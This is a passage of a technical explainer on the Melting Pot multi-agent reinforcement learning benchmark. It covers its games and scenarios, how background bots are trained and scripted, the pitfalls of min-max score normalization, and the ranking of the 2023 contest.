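In this game, two zaps are enough to permanently destroy a wall or to remove a player for the rest of the episode. All of the removed player's walls then become unclaimed. Each player starts in its own room, so the players have an obvious way to divide the map peacefully. A player who breaks into a neighbour's room might gain a lot of territory, but it destroys walls on the way in and leaves its own room unguarded. This gives its other neighbours a reason to invade, and the fighting can spread.

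Idle bots, as well as aggressive ones, can upset this peace. In one scenario, eight focal players share the map with a single idle bot. One of the players is likely to take over the bot's room, and Agapiou and colleagues suggest that the new owner may then have too much territory to defend, tempting others to attack.

Another scenario puts a focal player among eight idle bots. A group can score well with one idle neighbour without noticing that it is idle, since the other seven behave as usual. With eight idle neighbours, an agent that stays in its own room misses a very large reward. Comparing the two scores helps distinguish agents that respond to an opportunity from agents that carry on as before.

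### Pure conflict and pure common interest

Running With Scissors is rock, paper, scissors with objects to collect. In the 2022 version, a complete win earns 10 points and a complete loss loses 10, so the game is zero-sum. The score depends heavily on how far players have committed to one object. When one player collects paper and the other rock, the paper player wins about 0.6 points if each has picked up one object on top of the starting set, and about 3.9 if each has picked up five. But the longer a player spends collecting paper, the more chance its opponent has to notice and switch to scissors.

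The focal player can bluff against a bot that watches what it collects and goes for whatever beats that. It can pretend to want rock, wait for the bot to collect paper, and then collect scissors. Another bot always plays whatever would have beaten the focal player's last choice. To beat this bot, the focal player must change its choice after every round, cycling from rock to scissors to paper.

In two other kinds of game, teams compete with each other but teammates share the same interests. In Paintball, players try to capture a flag or control a hill, while zapping opponents and painting the ground to slow them down. In Hidden Agenda, four crewmates collect gems while an impostor, whose identity they don't know, tries to freeze them. All five players vote on whom to throw out. The crewmates win by delivering 32 gems or voting out the impostor, who wins if only one crewmate is left active.

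The players in Collaborative Cooking, which is based on Overcooked, have no conflict of interest. They put tomatoes in a pot, plate the soup and deliver it, and the only difficulty is coordinating. On the map called Forced, one player can reach the tomatoes and plates while the other can reach the pots and the delivery point, so neither can serve a dish alone. On Cramped, either player can do everything, but they keep getting in each other's way. Two larger maps have six and nine players. The bots include a skilled cook, the same cook from an earlier stage of training, and one that never moves, which leaves the focal player to do all the work.

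### Trust, trade and the choice of partner

In several games added in 2022, players can score well by cooperating but are free to refuse. In Gift Refinements, a player can consume a token for 1 point or give it away, in which case the recipient gets three tokens. Players can repeat this once, so a single token can become nine. Two players who trust each other can split these five and four, but a player who gives to a stranger may get nothing back. Coop Mining has iron, which anyone can mine alone for 1 point, and gold, which gives 8 points each to exactly two players who mine it within three time steps of each other. A player who starts mining gold and gets no help loses time it could have used to mine iron.

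Boat Race is more about choosing the right partner. Six players cross a river in pairs, eight times in a row, to reach apples on the other side. If both players in a boat paddle together, it advances one place every three steps. A player can instead flail, which has only a 10 per cent chance of moving the boat but doesn't depend on the partner. A player who paddles beside someone flailing loses 0.5 points each time. In one scenario, a focal player meets five bots, of which only one paddles. The player has enough races to try all five, or can identify the paddler by watching the other boats during the first race.

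Predator Prey poses the problem of staying together. A predator cannot eat its target if the prey within three squares outnumber the predators there, so a herd is safe. But the first animal to reach food eats it, so each is tempted to run ahead. The prey can also eat acorns, which are worth 18 points, while an apple is worth 1. An animal eating an acorn cannot move and doesn't count towards the herd's protection.

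### Allelopathic Harvest in numbers

Allelopathic Harvest combines several of these problems. Sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, initially split equally among red, green and blue. A player can replant an unripe berry in another colour or eat a ripe one. By default, eight players prefer red and eight prefer green. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and 1 point for any other.

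Each colour suppresses the others. If $b$ plants have a given colour, an unripe berry of that colour ripens on each step with probability

$$p = 5 \times 10^{-6} \times b.$$

If the 348 plants are split evenly among the three colours, the probability $p$ that a berry ripens on a given step is $5 \times 10^{-6} \times 116 = 0.00058$. If all the plants are the same colour, $p$ is 0.00174, three times as high. The average wait for a berry to ripen then falls from about 1,720 steps to about 575, in an episode of 2,000 steps.

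The table below shows the consequences for a whole episode, assuming that players eat berries as soon as they ripen and share them equally regardless of colour, and that the field starts in its final state. Real scores would be lower because planting takes time.

| Field | Berries ripening per step | Berries per player | Points for a player who prefers red | Points for a player who prefers green |
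|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 of each colour | 0.20 | 25 | 34 | 34 |
| 174 red, 174 green | 0.30 | 38 | 57 | 57 |
| 348 red | 0.61 | 76 | 151 | 76 |

Players who prefer green would rather have an all-green field, but even an all-red one gives them more than twice as much as the even split. An all-red field also beats a compromise of half red and half green. If each side ate only its favourite berries in the half-and-half field, everyone would score 76, which is no more than players who prefer green get from an all-red field.

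*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) describes two problems that make getting there hard. The *start-up problem* is that players hold back early on because they fear too few others will join in. The *free-rider problem* arises later, when most are contributing, because players can then hold back and live off the others' work.

The ripening formula shows how strong both problems are. When the colours are evenly split, turning one green plant red produces only about 0.02 extra berries over 2,000 steps, in total across all sixteen players. Once there are 300 red plants and 24 of each other colour, the same action produces about 5.5 extra berries, but the player who replanted it can expect only a sixteenth of them, about a third of a berry.

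Experiments with an earlier, five-colour version separated the two problems. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020) compared fields that started in one colour with mixed fields, and players who all liked the same colour with players split into competing groups. Even players who all liked the same colour failed to turn a mixed field into a single-colour one. They agreed on the colour, so this failure points to free riding. Converting a mixed field was harder still when players wanted different colours.

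Melting Pot gives players some means of enforcing a convention. A player turns the colour of the berries it last planted, and may turn white when it eats, so others can often see who has been working. A first zap freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If the player is zapped again within 50 steps, it is removed for another 25 steps and loses 10 points, the value of five of its favourite berries.

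The three scenarios in the 2022 version leave all of this unchanged and vary only who is playing:

- **Visiting green planters.** Four focal players who prefer red join twelve bots that plant green. Under the same assumptions as in the table, the visitors would score about 76 each in an all-green field. If they insisted on keeping 100 plants red, they would get about 51.
- **Visiting red planters.** The same kind of visitors join twelve bots that plant red. Their favourite colour is now also the local convention, and an all-red field would give them about 151 each.
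- **Receiving two planters.** Fourteen focal players, most of whom prefer red, meet two bots that plant either red or green. If the bots plant against the colour that the group has settled on, the focal players should zap them to limit the damage.

An agent that always plants red would look good among the red planters even while ignoring them. It would do badly among the green planters, where it should switch to green. But among fourteen of its own kind, switching to match two strangers would be a mistake. A good agent therefore has to notice both what the others are planting and how many of them are planting it.

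### Gaps in coverage

Leibo and colleagues wanted to cover the full range of strategic situations that researchers in the field commonly study, but they left out turn-based games such as chess and poker, games with realistic physics, and communication and language. The last is the largest omission, though they saw no obstacle to adding it later. Players in Melting Pot can signal only through their actions, as the child in Daycare does when it keeps reaching for the fruit it wants. This makes bargaining rather crude. In Fruit Market, a player can offer a certain number of apples for a certain number of bananas, but it cannot explain, promise or threaten anything in words.

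Both versions of Melting Pot include a table that matches each game with concepts such as reciprocity, deception, free riding and stubbornness. Leibo and colleagues and Agapiou and colleagues both warn that the table is "only intended as a rough guide" and not a serious attempt at classification, so it is not a reliable list of the abilities that the suite measures. The warning is justified, because the text of the 2021 paper puts Clean Up and the Prisoner's Dilemma among the games where conflicting interests outweigh shared ones, while its table marks both the other way round.

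## How the background players are made

The rules of a substrate stay the same across scenarios, so what a scenario tests depends mostly on its bots. Leibo and colleagues wanted other researchers to add their own scenarios, and they described bot-making as a three-stage routine of specification, training and quality control. Trivedi and colleagues say the new bots for the 2023 contest came from the same routine.

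### Specifying a behaviour

The designer decides how the bot should behave, then looks for a reward that would teach a learning agent to behave that way. The game's own reward often doesn't. In Commons Harvest, for example, zapping a rival can leave more apples for oneself, so Agapiou and colleagues trained pacifist bots by adding a penalty each time a bot chose to zap. The bots still learned to collect apples and still overharvested, but they never zapped anyone.

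An addition like this is called a *pseudoreward*. Pseudorewards are easy to write because the substrate's software reports an *event* whenever a player does something notable, such as zapping another player or eating an apple, and the event can depend on who was involved and where. For the 2021 version of Capture the Flag, Leibo and colleagues gave their bots 1 point for zapping an opponent, 2 for zapping the opponent carrying the flag, 3 for returning a dropped flag, 5 for picking up the enemy's flag and 25 for capturing it. An untrained bot may go a very long time without capturing a flag, but it will soon zap an opponent by accident and can learn from the point it earns.

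Leibo and colleagues consider training the bots much easier than training focal agents, which must learn from pixels and the game's own reward. The bots also see pixels when they play, so their advantage lies in the rewards used to train them. Researchers may use pseudorewards to train focal agents too, but they don't know which behaviour to reward. A bot's designer has one behaviour in mind and can reward it directly, while a focal agent has to do well with players its developers know nothing about, and no event in the game marks success at that.

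### Training and checking

Bots can overfit to their training partners just as focal agents can, and every focal population they meet will be new. In Running With Scissors, for example, a bot that specializes in paper might respond badly to an opponent that dodges if it has trained only with other specialists. Leibo and colleagues therefore train bots alongside some agents that are likely to resemble future focal agents. The rock, paper and scissors specialists trained with "free" bots that received only the game's real reward. The free bots usually don't appear in the finished scenario.

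Training partners can also shape a bot's behavior, even when the bot itself receives no pseudoreward. One scenario in Commons Harvest: Open needed bots that were quick to zap. Agapiou and colleagues gave these bots the normal reward but trained them with others that earned extra reward for zapping. The bots given the normal reward learned to zap readily and to evade zaps. In the 2021 version of Chicken, some bots trained mostly with committed hawks and doves and learned to look for doves to exploit. Leibo and colleagues call these bots gullible because a focal agent can pretend to be collecting dove objects and then play hawk.

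The designers test each candidate bot in 10 to 30 episodes with other, fixed bots, some of which trained with it and some of which did not. They check that a bot rewarded for a certain event brings it about, and they reject bots that fail. This will catch a bot that never learned the behaviour, but it can easily miss occasional faults. A bot that misbehaves in one episode out of 20 has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten episodes without misbehaving, and about a 21 per cent chance of getting through 30. The test also can't include the focal agents, the players that matter most, because other people will train them later.

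### Puppets

Some behaviours are hard to express as a single reward, especially when they depend on what other players do. For example, one Clean Up bot cleans only while others do. Rewarding it for cleaning would produce a bot that always cleans. Rewarding it only for cleaning while others clean might work, but the bot would then have to discover from pixels that the reward depends on what the others are doing.

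Leibo and colleagues combine a neural network that learns simple skills, such as cleaning and eating, with a short hand-written script that selects which skill to use. They call the combination a *puppet*.

During training, the network's goal switches at random intervals, and it earns reward for pursuing whichever goal is active. It therefore has to learn to stop one task partway through and start another, for instance to leave a half-clean river and head for the orchard.

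The puppet's network first passes the image of the game through layers that pick out visual patterns, then through a memory component (an LSTM) that keeps track of earlier steps. Leibo and colleagues' ordinary agents have the same basic structure, but the puppet also takes its goal as an input. The goal is encoded as a *one-hot vector* $g$, a list of zeros with a single 1. With two goals, cleaning could be $(1, 0)$ and eating $(0, 1)$. The network converts $g$ into a list of learned numbers, the *embedding* $e(g)$, and feeds this into the memory component along with the processed image.

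Instead of one policy, the network then produces several, written $\pi_z(a \mid x)$. Each gives a probability for every action $a$ when the bot has observed $x$. The bot acts on a weighted mixture of them:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \alpha_z(e)\, \pi_z(a \mid x), \qquad \alpha_z(e) = \frac{\exp(e_z)}{\sum_{k} \exp(e_k)}.$$

The second formula, known as *softmax*, turns the numbers in the embedding into positive weights that add up to 1.

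Take an invented puppet with three component policies, which mostly clean, mostly eat and mostly walk about. At some moment by the river, they fire the cleaning beam with probabilities 0.9, 0 and 0.1. If the embedding for the cleaning goal is $(2, 0, 1)$, the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, and the bot fires the beam with probability 0.62. If the embedding for eating is $(0, 2, 1)$, the first two weights swap and the probability falls to 0.11. (In a real puppet the components would change as well, because the goal also goes into the memory component.)

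The network learns the embeddings rather than using a fixed assignment of policies to goals, so two goals can share a component that is useful for both, like walking in the example. In the 2022 version, each goal also has its own estimate of future reward and its own rescaling of rewards, which should keep a goal with large rewards from outweighing one with small rewards.

Once the network can follow goals, the designer writes the script in ordinary Python, as rules of the form "if this event happens, switch to that goal". The Melting Pot developers call this script a *puppeteer*, and in their guide for contributors they tell designers to pick one from a library and fill in its settings. A designer can therefore make a bot more suspicious or more forgiving by changing a number, without retraining the network.

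### Reciprocators and grudge-holders

The Clean Up reciprocator's behavior depends heavily on its threshold of two other cleaners. Its script works from game events, so the bot can presumably respond to cleaning outside its field of view, which a focal player cannot do.

In 2021 the thresholds were lower, at one other cleaner for the ordinary reciprocator and two for the suspicious one. Leibo and colleagues note that the second rule makes it best for focal agents to tolerate a surplus cleaner. If two focal agents and the suspicious bot are cleaning, one focal agent might go back to the orchard because two cleaners are usually enough for the river. The bot would then see only one other cleaner and leave too, and one cleaner is too few.

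Groups of these bots can also keep one another cleaning. Even at the 2022 threshold of three, if five suspicious bots are cleaning, each sees four others, so all five continue without help and the focal players can eat without cleaning. Agapiou and colleagues say that at least three focal players need to clean at the beginning to get the bots started, but this scenario has only two. Taken literally, the rule means that the bots never start unless one of them cleans by accident.

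In the Prisoner's Dilemma, some bots retaliate against defection. The script first has the bot collect cooperation objects and counts how often other players defect on it. When the count reaches $k$, the script switches the bot's goal to defection for the rest of the episode. Agapiou and colleagues set $k$ to 1, 2 or 3. The table gives a focal player's total payoff after 50 encounters with one such bot, assuming that both always make pure choices and get the full payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

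| Focal player's plan | One-strike bot | Two-strike bot | Three-strike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Defect once, then copy the bot's last move | 53 | 152 | 152 |
| Defect twice, then copy the bot's last move | 54 | 57 | 154 |
| Always defect | 54 | 58 | 62 |

A player who knows how many defections the bot tolerates can gain 2 or 4 points by defecting up to that limit, but a player who guesses wrong loses nearly 100. Agapiou and colleagues therefore recommend cooperating first and retaliating only against defectors, even though a player can sometimes defect without being punished.

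In the 2021 version of Chicken, which has eight players, a grudge-holding bot that has been wronged plays hawk from then on against everyone it meets, not just the player who wronged it. This turns other bots of the same kind hawkish too, and soon none of them plays dove. Leibo and colleagues note that a focal agent could still profit by playing dove until just before the end and then switching to hawk, because every episode lasted exactly 1,000 steps. Most of the 2022 games in this family have no fixed end. After step 1,000, the episode has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each further 100 steps, so an agent can't know when it is safe to switch.

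Other scripts reward retaliation. One Prisoner's Dilemma bot starts by defecting and switches to Tit for Tat only if the focal player defects back. An agent that had learned always to cooperate would do well with the grudge-holders, but this bot would exploit it for the whole episode.

### Picking bots from a crowd

Designers can also let training produce a variety of agents and keep the ones they want. For Allelopathic Harvest, Agapiou and colleagues chose one group of agents from a wider set because they tended to plant more green berries, and another because they tended to plant red. The bots otherwise learned to eat, plant and zap in whatever way earned reward, which probably makes them more natural co-players than a bot with a single fixed purpose.

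The drawback is that designers can choose only from what training happens to produce. "More green than the others" is also a relative standard, so how strongly a chosen bot favours green depends on the rest of the set. If some of the twelve green planters favour green only slightly more than average, the visitors who prefer red may resist them more easily than Agapiou and colleagues suggest.

In Collaborative Cooking, the designers used an early version of the skilled chef as a weaker partner. This is an easy way to get partners of different ability, but the early version may already have many of the later version's habits, so the two probably differ more in skill than in style. The unhelpful partner never moves, so it needs no training.

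### What designers leave out

All these methods require somebody to have thought of the behaviour, or at least recognized it as worth keeping. In Commons Harvest: Closed, for example, Agapiou and colleagues wrote the scenarios as if the best solution were to shut others out of the rooms, and had never seen agents learn to take turns. So the bots either overharvest peacefully or zap their way in and harvest carefully. If a focal population did learn to take turns, no scenario would test whether it could do so with unfamiliar players that had also learned to.

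Scripted behaviour is also regular enough for a human developer to plan around. Trivedi and colleagues describe contest agents for Clean Up that got a reciprocating bot to start cleaning and then left to eat apples. One of the top six teams knew about the grudge-holding bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma and concluded that the game encouraged defection, the opposite of what Agapiou and colleagues advise. Contestants could learn these rules from the code of 22 public scenarios instead of working them out from play. The 51 scenarios used for the final ranking were secret but varied the same elements, and the organizers later admitted that the secret scenarios resembled the public ones more than expected.

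Some background bots cannot cope with unfamiliar partners. The skilled chefs perform very well if their partner does its share. But in Agapiou and colleagues' tests, an agent that moved at random did better beside them than any trained agent did, because it stayed out of their way while the trained agents interfered. The trained agents were evidently poor partners, but a low score in this kitchen also partly reflects the chefs' inability to work around a clumsy partner, as a human cook would try to do.

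Neither Melting Pot paper measures how much the bots differ from one another or compares them with human players. The closest thing to a measure of variety comes from the contest, where Trivedi and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the scores of eight entries from little more than the entry, the game and four labels. The labels recorded whether a scenario was in resident or visitor mode and whether it called for defence or flexibility. The model's average squared error was 0.012, compared with 0.042 for guessing each entry's average score. So a few broad features account for much of the difference between scenarios, though some of the model's accuracy must come from knowing the game.

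Some of the bots clearly don't behave like people. Few people would switch between cleaning and eating every 200 steps regardless of the state of the river, or punish seven others forever because one of them cheated. This matters because the suite's motivating example is a car that has to share the road with human drivers. Researchers working on fully cooperative games have tried to do better by choosing partners with an algorithm or training them on recorded human play.

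Leibo and colleagues say the suite will improve along with learning algorithms, because developers can turn the latest agents into new bots. This should make the bots more skilled, producing, for example, a chef that can work around a bad partner or a hawk that isn't fooled by a feint. It would do less for variety, since an agent trained through self-play follows the conventions of its own group, and someone still has to decide which conventions belong in the test. New bots also make old scores obsolete, as happened when version 2.0 replaced the entire first set.

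Outside contributors could add more variety. The Melting Pot guide lets them train bots however they like, as long as they supply a saved model. A new scenario needs little more than a description, the number of players on each side and a list of bots to draw from. A contributor who had seen agents take turns in Commons Harvest could add those agents as bots without building anything else.

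## Turning raw returns into comparable scores

Focal per-capita return is a fair way to compare two populations in the same scenario, but averaging it across games isn't meaningful because each game has its own scale. In one King of the Hill scenario from the 2021 version, agents trained with V-MPO averaged 627.8 points and agents trained with A3C averaged −895.0. In one Pure Coordination scenario, the lowest average was 0.2 points, from a player that moved at random, and the highest was 3.7, from agents trained directly with the bots. The first gap is over 400 times the second, so an average of returns from the two scenarios would depend almost entirely on performance in King of the Hill.

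*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual way to make scores comparable across tasks. Researchers pick two reference performances for each task, assign them the scores 0 and 1, and rescale all other results linearly. For Atari video games, the references are usually a random player and an average human. Melting Pot's designers also used a random player, but replaced the human with agents trained on the test itself.

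### The min-max formula

Agapiou and colleagues rescale returns separately for each scenario, giving 0 to the worst agent and 1 to the best. This is called *min-max normalization*. If $R$ is an agent's focal per-capita return in a scenario, and $R_{\text{worst}}$ and $R_{\text{best}}$ are the lowest and highest returns that any of the compared agents achieved there, its score is

$$s = \frac{R - R_{\text{worst}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

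The comparison includes two special kinds of agent, which Agapiou and colleagues intended only as rough lower and upper bounds. The *random agent*, which should normally score lowest, ignores what it sees and picks each action with equal probability. An *exploiter*, which should normally score highest, trains directly on one test scenario, with the same bots that the other agents first meet in the test. It maximizes its own reward and trains for $10^9$ steps, as many as the ordinary agents.

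The table applies the formula to returns that Leibo and colleagues published in 2021, when the method was the same. It leaves out the agents trained on group reward, none of which came first or last in these two scenarios.

| Agent | Pure Coordination: return | Score | King of the Hill: return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.2 | 0.00 | −990.6 | 0.00 |
| OPRE | 1.1 | 0.26 | −942.4 | 0.03 |
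| V-MPO | 1.8 | 0.46 | 627.8 | 1.00 |
| A3C | 2.7 | 0.71 | −895.0 | 0.06 |
| Exploiter | 3.7 | 1.00 | −991.1 | 0.00 |

The references work as intended in Pure Coordination, where A3C's score of 0.71 means its agents got 71 per cent of the way from random play to the level of agents that had practised with these bots. In King of the Hill, the exploiter came last and V-MPO got a perfect score for being the best agent tested, but nobody knows how much better an agent could do.

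An agent's score can also change even if its behaviour stays the same. If Leibo and colleagues had left out V-MPO, A3C would have been the best agent in the King of the Hill scenario, and its score would have been 1.00 instead of 0.06. Min-max scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same reference returns.

### Why exploiters fail

An agent that has trained on the test ought to beat agents that haven't. Leibo and colleagues give two reasons why it sometimes doesn't.

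The bots can be too strong for an exploiter to learn from. In King of the Hill, an exploiter starts as a beginner against a skilled team. Its return of about −991 in an episode of 1,000 steps suggests that its opponents held the hill almost throughout, so it rarely had any success to learn from. Agents in self-play have an easier start because their opponents are also beginners and improve at about the same pace.

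The other reason is that each exploiter maximizes its own return, which works badly when several of them must cooperate. In one Clean Up scenario from 2021, the exploiters averaged 0.0 points, while V-MPO agents trained on group reward averaged 28.4. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share rewards might provide a better upper bound in such games.

An exploiter also inherits the weaknesses of its learning algorithm. In 2021 all the exploiters used A3C, which did poorly in the game Chemistry: Branched Chain Reaction. Although V-MPO agents had never met the game's bots, they outscored the exploiters in all four scenarios with bots, in one case by 56.5 points to 20.4.

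In the 2022 version, Agapiou and colleagues list the following scenarios in which an exploiter did no better than the random agent. Scenario numbers start at 0.

| Substrate | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Clean Up | 1 |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped and Figure Eight | 2 on each map |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | 3 |
| Paintball: King of the Hill | 0, 1 and 3 |
| Predator Prey: Random Forest | 3 |
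| Running With Scissors: Repeated | 0 to 4 |
| Territory: Inside Out | 1 |

Training new exploiters with OPRE instead of ACB, an updated version of A3C, fixed the five Running With Scissors scenarios. The new exploiters did very well, so the problem had been the algorithm, not the task. That leaves 11 scenarios without a working exploiter, or about 4 per cent of the suite.

The Clean Up scenario is the one with three free riders. In the four cooking scenarios, the partner never moves, so the focal player gets no reward until it completes the whole recipe alone. Earlier research on the game relied on a pseudoreward for intermediate steps. The software can add one, but Agapiou and colleagues left it out to treat all games alike.

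When the exploiter fails, the best ordinary agent scores 1 even if it performs poorly. For example, in a 2021 cooking scenario with one kind of bot, the trained agents averaged between 0.0 and 0.3 points and the exploiter averaged 34.0, so every trained agent scored below 0.01. If the exploiter had learned nothing, the agents with 0.3 points would have scored 1.00. Agapiou and colleagues therefore warn that scores look artificially high in the scenarios they list.

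### When random play wins

The low reference can also fail. In scenario 0 of Collaborative Cooking, the random agent beat every other agent by staying out of the skilled chef's way. Since the formula gives the best agent a score of 1, random play gets the top score, and a trained agent's score mostly reflects how little it interfered. On each of the four maps in the table above, another of the three scenarios has an unsound reference because the partner never moves. The average for each of these maps therefore includes at most one scenario with sound references.

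There were signs of the problem in 2021. In a kitchen where both players could reach everything, one scenario gave these averages: 268.0 for the exploiter, 252.2 for A3C, 247.8 for the random agent and 161.5 for V-MPO. On the min-max scale, the random agent scores

$$\frac{247.8 - 161.5}{268.0 - 161.5} = 0.81,$$

and V-MPO scores 0. All the trained agents had averaged 0.0 points when they cooked among themselves, so the bots must have been doing nearly all the work. A reader who saw only A3C's normalized score of 0.85 could easily conclude that A3C had learned to cook.

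Random play also beat some, but not most, trained agents in two Territory scenarios. One was the visit to eight idle neighbours in Territory: Rooms.

### The Coins artefact

Coins has the opposite problem, because the random agent does so badly that every other agent looks good. On average, half the coins are each player's colour. If two players ignore colour and take 40 coins each, each gains 40 points but loses 2 for each of the roughly 20 coins of its own colour that the other took, so both finish near 0. If they took only coins of their own colour, both would finish well above 0.

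A random player finishes far below 0. It collects few coins and loses 2 points each time its partner takes a coin of the random player's colour. Most of the game's bots will end up taking coins of both colours, either from the start or to punish the random player for taking theirs by accident.

The returns in the next table are invented. The third column rescales them so that random play scores 0 and the best agent tested scores 1. The last column uses more informative reference points, so that two players who both ignore colour score 0 and two who both cooperate score 1.

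| Player | Invented return | Score from random play to best agent tested | Score from mutual defection to mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | −90 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| Agent A, ignores colour | 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Agent B, ignores colour | 5 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Best agent tested, ignores colour | 10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| A cooperative agent that nobody has trained | 60 | 1.50 | 1.00 |

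On the usual scale, all three trained agents seem close to perfect, although none has learned to cooperate. Adding the cooperative agent to the comparison would help only partly. Its return would become the new 1.00, but Agent A would still score 0.60 because most of the scale would cover the gap between terrible play and ordinary selfishness.

Agapiou and colleagues found a real example of this by watching their agents play Coins. The normalized scores were high, but none of the algorithms had learned to cooperate. The researchers report this artefact for all the Coins scenarios. That is puzzling for the scenario in which the bot takes only coins of its own colour, because a random player can't lose points to that bot unless the bot makes mistakes.

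### The contest's scale

The 2023 contest needed reference scores that would stay fixed as new entries arrived. In each scenario, the worst baseline from the 2022 report scored 0 and the best scored 1, according to the official rule published by AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest. A team could score below 0 or above 1. A score of 1.2 meant that its agents had beaten the best baseline by a fifth of the gap between the best and worst baselines.

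Trivedi and colleagues describe these reference scores in two ways. They say in explaining the evaluation that they used the best and worst baseline scores, but in their list of baselines they say that a random policy and exploiters supplied the best and worst methods. *Evaluation Score Update*, an AIcrowd notice to contestants, explains the difference. The leaderboard at first set the exploiter's score to 1 and the random agent's to 0 in every scenario. The organizers then noticed that this did not match the 2022 report and switched to the best and worst baselines, whichever those were. They also used the corrected scale for the final evaluation.

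According to the notice, the two methods give the same references in most scenarios, so the baselines must include the exploiters and the random agent. In most scenarios, a score above 1 therefore meant beating agents that had trained on that scenario. The best baseline could also differ between scenarios. A hypothetical agent that matched the best baseline in every scenario would average 1.0, and any single baseline would average less unless it was the best in all of them.

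The organizers told contestants that the correction would act as a scale factor, the same for all teams, and should not significantly change the ranking. It preserves the order of teams within each scenario but can change the order of their averages, because it changes how much each scenario counts. In an invented scenario, the random agent gets 0 points, the exploiter 10 and the best baseline 40. Team A gets 10 points and Team B gets 20, so their scores are 1.0 and 2.0 on the old scale but 0.25 and 0.50 on the new one. If the only other scenario gives A 0.8 and B 0.5 on both scales, B has the higher average on the old scale (1.25 to 0.90) and A has the higher average on the new one (0.525 to 0.50).

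At least two of the contest's 22 public scenarios needed the correction. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than random play. The old scale therefore divided by a number that was close to zero or negative, and a team that got its agents to clean could have received an enormous score. In the Territory: Rooms scenario that involved visiting idle neighbours, the random agent did not score the lowest.

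### From many scenarios to one ranking

The contest averaged a team's scores over the scenarios of each substrate, or game, and then averaged the four results, which kept games with many scenarios from dominating. Of the 22 public scenarios, nine belonged to Clean Up and three to Allelopathic Harvest, so a plain average would have given Clean Up 41 per cent of the weight and Allelopathic Harvest 14 per cent. The two-step average gave each game 25 per cent, so one Allelopathic Harvest scenario counted three times as much as one Clean Up scenario.

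The same method gives a less balanced result across the full suite, where the "in the Matrix" family and the kitchens would together make up 45 per cent of an average over substrates. Leibo and colleagues caution that a ranking depends on how much each scenario contributes to the overall score.

A mean also lets a very high score in one game make up for failure in another, especially when scores can rise above 1. Here are scores for four invented teams on the contest's scale.

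| Team | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 | Game 4 | Mean | Interquartile mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.1 | **1.25** | **1.20** | 2.50 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | **1.75** |
| C | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.25 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.50 |

Team A has the highest mean even though it comes last in two of the four games. Trivedi and colleagues report a similar result in the contest, where the top two teams excelled in a few games and did very badly in others. They concluded afterwards that ranking teams on each game separately would have prevented this.

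*Average rank* is one way to do this. Each team gets a rank in each game, with 1 for the best, and the team with the lowest average wins. Team A ranks 1, 4, 4 and 1, so it drops to third overall, and the consistent Team B wins.

Ranks also have drawbacks. They don't reflect the size of a lead, so Team A's huge margin in Game 1 counts for no more than Team B's margin of 0.1 in Game 3. They also depend on who else takes part. If Team D withdraws, Team A's last places become thirds and its average rank improves to 2.00, while Team C's stays at 2.25. Team A then overtakes Team C, although neither team's agents have played differently. Other options include Elo ratings, which Leibo and colleagues also report, and voting methods that treat each game as a voter.

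Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all tasks and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the middle half. It is less sensitive to a few extreme results than the mean is, and it uses more of the data than the median, which would stay the same even if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the tasks. With one score per game, as in the table, it is the average of a team's two middle scores.

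The contest's organizers checked their ranking using the interquartile mean, calculated over episodes. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* states that the ranking held, though the teams' scores were much closer together. A few unusual episodes evidently did not decide the order.

It is much weaker evidence that the ranking was fair to consistent teams. In the invented table, too, Team A stays first under the interquartile mean, because discarding a quarter of the results at each end can't remove the effect of two exceptional games out of four. Its lead only shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10. Trivedi and colleagues also estimated each team's separate abilities, producing capability profiles rather than a single score.

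### Luck in training

All these methods take the agents' scores as given, but training the same algorithm again with different random numbers can produce quite different agents. Leibo and colleagues trained each algorithm once per substrate, and Agapiou and colleagues three times.

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much the number of training runs can matter by training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then drawing smaller samples from the results. A reliable median took closer to 50 to 100 runs than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough. Even with 100 runs in each set, two sets from the same algorithm could have medians that differed by 20 per cent. The interquartile mean needed fewer runs, which is one of their main reasons for preferring it. They also recommend publishing a range of plausible values with every overall score.

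The contest did publish such ranges, and those of the top 12 teams hardly overlapped. With 80 episodes per scenario, the organizers could be fairly sure which submitted agents scored higher, and that was enough for awarding prizes. But the teams submitted agents that were already trained, so the ranges don't include luck in training, and a winning team's method might not produce equally good agents if somebody ran it again.

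## How standard learning algorithms performed

Leibo and colleagues (2021) and Agapiou and colleagues (2022) tested the same three learning algorithms, training some agents to maximize their own reward and others to maximize the group's. On average, the selfish agents did better with unfamiliar co-players, but not in several social dilemmas, especially Clean Up, where selfish agents earned no reward when they played with each other.

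### The algorithms

All the agents had small neural networks of the same basic design, with a memory component of 128 units. The algorithms differed mainly in how they trained the network.

The simplest algorithm is an *actor-critic* method. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how much reward the agent will collect from now on. If the critic predicts 5 more points and the agent then collects 8, the algorithm makes the agent's recent actions more likely in similar situations. If the agent collects only 2, the algorithm makes those actions less likely. Leibo and colleagues called their version A3C, after a well-known algorithm. Agapiou and colleagues renamed it ACB, for "Actor-Critic Baseline", because it differed so much from the original A3C that the name confused people.

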